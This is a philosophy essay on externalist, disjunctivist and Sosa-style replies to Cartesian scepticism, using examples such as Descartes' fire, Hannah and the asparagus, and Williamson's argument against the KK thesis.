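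A more serious objection is that Williamson's view makes knowledge too hard to get. If everything I know is part of my evidence, then everything I know has a probability of 1 on my evidence. Dodd (2007), in *Why Williamson Should Be a Sceptic*, argues that this leads to a fairly radical scepticism. In Turri's story, Maxwell left his car in space C8 this morning. It is natural to say both that he knows where it is and that there is a small chance someone has stolen it. But on Williamson's view, if Maxwell knows that the car is there, the chance of theft on his evidence is zero. This is easier to accept about a fire Descartes is looking at than about the many things we take ourselves to know without looking.

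### Seeing the fire as a reason

If someone asked Descartes, while he was awake, why he believed there was a fire, he would probably say, "I can see it." John McDowell and Duncan Pritchard think this is his reason. Their view is called disjunctivism because it says that when there seems to him to be a fire, *either* he sees that there is one *or* he merely seems to. These are different states, and they give him different reasons, even if he cannot always tell them apart.

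Echeverri (2022), in *Epistemological Disjunctivism and the Conditionality Problem for Externalism*, quotes Pritchard's definition of epistemological disjunctivism, which says that in the best cases of perceptual knowledge, we know something because we have a reason for believing it that is both factive and reflectively accessible. A *factive* reason is one that we cannot have unless the belief is true. Seeing that there is a fire is such a reason, because nobody can see that there is a fire if there isn't one. The deceived Descartes therefore lacks this reason. On this view, the argument from underdetermination fails, because the waking Descartes' reason favours the fire over any deception in which there is no fire.

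A reason is "reflectively accessible" to Descartes if, roughly, he can find out what it is by thinking about it. This distinguishes disjunctivism from simpler forms of externalism. Philosophers often discuss people who can reliably sort male chicks from female ones without any idea how they do it. An externalist may say that these people know which chicks are male, but they can't support their claims if challenged. According to the disjunctivist, Descartes can answer a challenge by saying that he sees the fire.

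As Haddock explains McDowell's view, Descartes can know by reflection that he sees a fire, and does not merely seem to, because the ability that lets him know the fire is there also lets him know that he sees it. The ability is fallible, and in the bad case it gives him neither piece of knowledge. But it does not follow that it gives him no more when it succeeds than when it fails, just as an archer's occasional misses do not mean that she never hits the target.

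This answers one bad argument against disjunctivism, but there is another difficulty. If Descartes can know by reflection that he sees a fire, and knows that nobody can see a fire that isn't there, he seems able to prove by reflection that there is a fire. That is absurd in much the same way as Garrison deducing from his own thoughts that Donald existed. According to Echeverri, Pritchard answers that this kind of reflection is not wholly independent of experience. Descartes can reflect on the fact that he sees a fire only because he has looked. That removes the absurdity, but it also makes his reason less accessible than it sounded, since he can reach it by reflection only when he really does see the fire.

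### "If his theory is true"

In "Understanding Human Knowledge in General" (1989), Stroud imagines that Descartes has become an externalist. He holds that God makes his clear and distinct ideas true, and that he can therefore know things through them without first establishing that God does so. Stroud grants that if this theory is true, Descartes knows what he thinks he knows. But Descartes also wants to understand *how* he knows it. Stroud concludes that Descartes must see himself as having a reason to accept the theory, and that recognising that it "would explain his knowledge if it were true" is not enough (quoted in Hauptli 2013, *Lecture Supplement on Barry Stroud's "Understanding Human Knowledge In General"*).

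The difficulty does not arise when we study other people. If I want to know whether my neighbour can recognise birds, I can compare what he says with the birds in the garden. I can rely on my own knowledge of birds because I am not trying to explain that knowledge. But if I want to know how anyone, including me, knows anything about the world, I cannot take my own knowledge of the garden for granted.

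Stroud's complaint also applies to Williamson and the disjunctivists. Williamson can tell me that *if* I am in the good case, my evidence includes the fire, and McDowell can tell me that *if* I see the fire, I have an excellent reason to believe in it. But I wanted to know whether these conditions hold. Stroud calls having only the conditional answer a "disappointingly second-best position", even for someone whose theory is correct.

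He accepts that we have knowledge of the world. Pritchard and Ranalli's *On Metaepistemological Scepticism* shows that he thinks we know there are tables because we see them, and that I can even see that someone else sees a table and so knows it is there. He requires an *understanding* of how knowledge of the world is possible, not that people know that they know. If everyone knew that there were external things but nobody knew that anyone knew it, nobody could answer the philosopher's question. What I learn by watching someone look at a table cannot answer it in full generality either, because I am using my knowledge of one part of the world to explain knowledge of another.

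### Perceivers and crystal-ball gazers

The American philosopher Ernest Sosa replies to Stroud by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* is true belief that comes from a reliable ability, whether or not the believer has any opinion about that ability. *Reflective knowledge* also requires the believer to regard their own abilities as reliable. Descartes can reach the higher grade by studying light, eyes and the brain. He has to use his eyes to do this, but Sosa does not think this circle is vicious.

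The obvious objection is that anyone could do the same. A man who forms his beliefs by gazing into a crystal ball could consult the ball about whether crystal balls are reliable, and get the answer that they are. According to Pérez Chico's *Metascepticism and the Traditional Epistemological Project* (2026), Sosa answers that the two cases differ because "gazing is not reliable while perceiving is". So perceivers can come to know that their method is reliable, while the gazer cannot.

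Stroud replies that each of them can equally say that he has knowledge if his method is reliable, and each believes that his own method is reliable and the other's is not. If they consult their experience to settle the matter, both will be content with the result.

The American philosopher Richard Fumerton makes a similar point against externalists in general. Suppose Descartes records every evening, in two columns, whether there seemed to be a fire and whether there was one. After a thousand evenings the columns match perfectly. But he filled in both by looking at the fireplace, so they would also have matched if the genius had been deceiving him. Fumerton calls this way of defending perception "blatant, indeed pathetic circularity", and thinks that if externalism permits it, something is wrong with externalism.

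Sosa is right that two people can tell the same story even though one is in a much better position to know whether it is true. An honest witness and a liar may both say "I saw him in Cleveland", and only the honest one knows that the suspect was there. But Sosa's point doesn't help someone who doubts whether he is like the perceiver or the gazer. To apply it, he would already have to know that his own method is the reliable one.

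Stroud's comparison has a weakness. The gazer sees only images in a ball and has to get from them to the rest of the world. To be in the same position, the perceiver must perceive only his own experiences. J. Adam Carter, whom Pérez Chico discusses, says that his fellow externalist Sosa need not accept this, and an externalist can agree with Stroud that we see tables and fires. Stroud answers that a theory of knowledge then has no deep question left to settle. His complaint therefore has force only if the sceptic has already separated all our supposed knowledge of the world from what we perceive. Descartes' evening by the fire was meant to make that separation, but the sceptic needs a disputed bridging principle to generalise from it.

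Pérez Chico thinks the real disagreement between Sosa and Stroud is about what would count as success. Sosa points out that we cannot support the reliability of perception without using perception, or the reliability of reasoning without using reasoning, and concludes that it is unreasonable to ask for such support. Stroud agrees that nobody can supply it, but he keeps asking for it. If we keep to the original aim, he says, we can never reach "the kind of understanding that would satisfy us".

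*Epistemological Externalism and the Project of Traditional Epistemology* argues that we have no compelling reason to take up the traditional project if even a minimal externalism is right. On this minimal view, knowledge depends on some facts about the world besides the truth of the belief. Almost everyone accepts this because of examples like the Duke of Devonshire's lucky dream. Someone could still want the understanding that Stroud describes, but would need a reason to regard its absence as a failure of our knowledge.

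### Knowing and being able to claim it

Wright distinguishes two easily confused kinds of scepticism. *First-order* scepticism is the view that we do not know things about the world. *Second-order* scepticism is the view that even if we do know such things, we are in no position to claim that we do. He thinks that externalists who defeat the first may still be vulnerable to the second.

In the argument from closure, the sceptic claims that I do not know that I am not being deceived into believing there is a fire. Externalists reply that the sceptic has no grounds for this claim. My belief that I am not deceived may come from a reliable method, or it may be *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false. If there is no evil genius, there could not easily have been one. So, for all the sceptic can show, I know that I am not deceived.

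But the externalist has said only that I *may* know this. Whether I do depends on facts outside me, and the externalist cannot vouch for them any more than the sceptic can. Write K*p* for "I know that *p*", F for "There is a fire" and D for "I am in a fireless deception." Wright's second-order argument, adapted to the fire, is:

1. Not K[K(not D)].
2. K[if K(F), then K(not D)].
3. So not K[K(F)].

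The second line holds if I know that closure is true in this case. If I also knew that I knew about the fire, I could deduce that I knew I was not deceived, contrary to the first line. So I do not know that I know there is a fire.

The externalist may give the same reply again, that the sceptic has no right to assert the first line either, since I may reliably believe that I know. Wright argues that this strategy is unstable. If having no right to assert something means that one's belief in it is not safe or reliable, the externalist cannot be sure that the sceptic lacks the right. If the genius had always deceived everyone, and could not easily have failed to, a gloomy person who believed in the deception would have a safe belief, and could safely infer that nobody knows that they are not deceived.

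To criticise the sceptic whatever the facts are, the externalist must instead mean that nothing the sceptic can find by reflection supports the claim. This is an internalist standard, and the sceptic can apply it to us. If nothing I can find by reflection supports the claim that I am not deceived, and closure holds for this standard too, then I am in no position to claim that I know there is a fire.

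Wright has found a real gap in the externalist's reply. But the argument for second-order scepticism depends on the premise that reflection gives me no support for thinking that I am not deceived, and several philosophers have denied this without relying on externalism. Vogel starts from appearances and argues that the ordinary world is the better explanation of them, and Wright's own entitlements are available to anyone who reflects. Externalism's inability to refute second-order scepticism is therefore not enough to establish it.

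### Hannah and the asparagus

Disjunctivists seem able to close the gap, because they think the waking Descartes can cite what he sees. Pritchard recommends the view for this reason. He says externalists sidestep the sceptic by making our knowledge depend on facts we can't access by reflection. Echeverri argues that disjunctivism does the same one level up, and calls this the *conditionality problem*.

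In his example, a woman called Hannah sees some asparagus at a market stall and rings her husband to ask whether he would like it for lunch. She has been writing a paper on scepticism, and after the call she remembers the story of the brain in a vat. Does she know that she sees asparagus? She cannot settle this by replying that she sees it, which would be like checking an eyewitness's honesty by asking the witness. So she turns to the disjunctivist's theory, and reasons as follows:

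1. I believe that I see asparagus.
2. If my surroundings are suitable and my senses are working properly, I can know by reflection that I see asparagus.
3. My surroundings are suitable and my senses are working properly.
4. So I can know by reflection that I see asparagus.

Hannah gets stuck at the third line. She cannot learn from the theory that this line is true, and she cannot find out by reflection, because everything would seem the same to her if it were false. Echeverri thinks that if she cannot claim to know that she sees asparagus, she also loses what was supposed to support her claim that there is asparagus on the stall.

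McDowell can repeat that being fallible does not prevent Hannah from knowing that she sees asparagus. Echeverri agrees that this makes her knowledge possible, but says it does not entitle her to claim that she knows. Pritchard also replies by distinguishing possibilities of error that someone has merely raised from those that someone has given a reason to believe. Hannah would have to answer a greengrocer who told her that the stall sold wax vegetables, but she may ignore a possibility that is merely raised. Pritchard argues that the possibility of being a brain in a vat can only ever be merely raised, because it casts doubt on all empirical evidence and so no empirical evidence could support it.

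This is close to Leite's reason for dismissing the demon, and it has the same limitation. Echeverri imagines that Hannah really is a brain in a vat and seems to hear someone tell her so. By Pritchard's rule, she may reasonably ignore the remark, even though it is true. But the rule gives her no evidence about whether her senses are working.

Echeverri traces the problem to the demand that we explain all our knowledge of the world at once. Under that demand, Hannah has to set aside everything she knows about markets, vegetables and her own eyes, and then use a theory to recover it. He thinks disjunctivists should reject the demand. They can begin with the ordinary assumption that people often see what is in front of them, and use their view to show that the sceptic's argument has a false premise. Disjunctivism would still answer the argument from underdetermination, but Echeverri doubts that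 it would then have much advantage over other forms of externalism.

### Whether the complaint shows ignorance

Suppose Hannah cannot get past the third line. Stroud's complaint doesn't show that she therefore fails to know there is asparagus on the stall. She would fail to know if knowing required her to confirm every condition for knowledge without relying on anything she knows about the world, but his complaint includes no argument that it does. He meant this requirement as a condition on understanding. If it were a condition on knowing, no theory could allow her to know, however much it asked of her own reasons, because everyone agrees that she knows there is asparagus only if there is some, and reflection alone cannot establish that there is.

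There is also some reason to think that people often know things without knowing that they know them, even when no evil genius is in question. Williamson gives an argument that we can adapt to Descartes' distant tower. Suppose the tower is 100 feet high. Descartes can see that it is not 1 foot high, but from so far away he cannot judge heights to the nearest foot. So if the tower is one foot taller than a given height, he does not know that it is not that height. He knows this about his eyesight. Now assume the KK thesis:

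1. Descartes knows that the tower is not 1 foot high.
2. So he knows that he knows this. (KK thesis)
3. He knows that if the tower is 2 feet high, he does not know that it is not 1 foot high.
4. So he can deduce, and come to know, that the tower is not 2 feet high.

By the same reasoning, Descartes can come to know that the tower is not 3 feet high, then that it is not 4, and eventually that it is not 100. But it is 100 feet high, and nobody can know something false. Williamson concludes that the KK thesis is wrong. For some height, Descartes knows that the tower is not that height, but does not know that he knows it.

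Haddock thinks such arguments misconstrue the thesis by treating knowing that I know as knowledge of a second fact, about me, and I might lack that knowledge while knowing the first fact. On his version, knowing that I know there is a fire is just being able to say there is a fire in a way that reveals it to be true, and anyone who knows there is a fire can do that. If he is right, Descartes has no second fact to find out. But this does little to help someone who wonders whether he has the ability or only seems to have it.

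Fumerton thinks that philosophers want assurance, and that we can sometimes have it. When I am in pain, the pain is before my mind, and nothing could give me more assurance that I am in pain. He denies that I can be aware of a fire in this way, because a hallucination could give me the same justification for believing there is one. A disjunctivist will reject that reason, since it depends on the assumption that seeing a fire gives me no better justification than seeming to see one. Even so, when I see a fire I can still wonder whether I really see it, and it is much harder to wonder whether I am really in pain when I am.

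A person can therefore have knowledge without the assurance that Stroud and Fumerton are looking for. On an externalist view, the waking Descartes is like the atheist who is clearly aware of a theorem but cannot answer the doubt about his own mind. Descartes knows that there is a fire, but externalism alone does not give him an answer if someone asks how he can be sure that the genius is not deceiving him.
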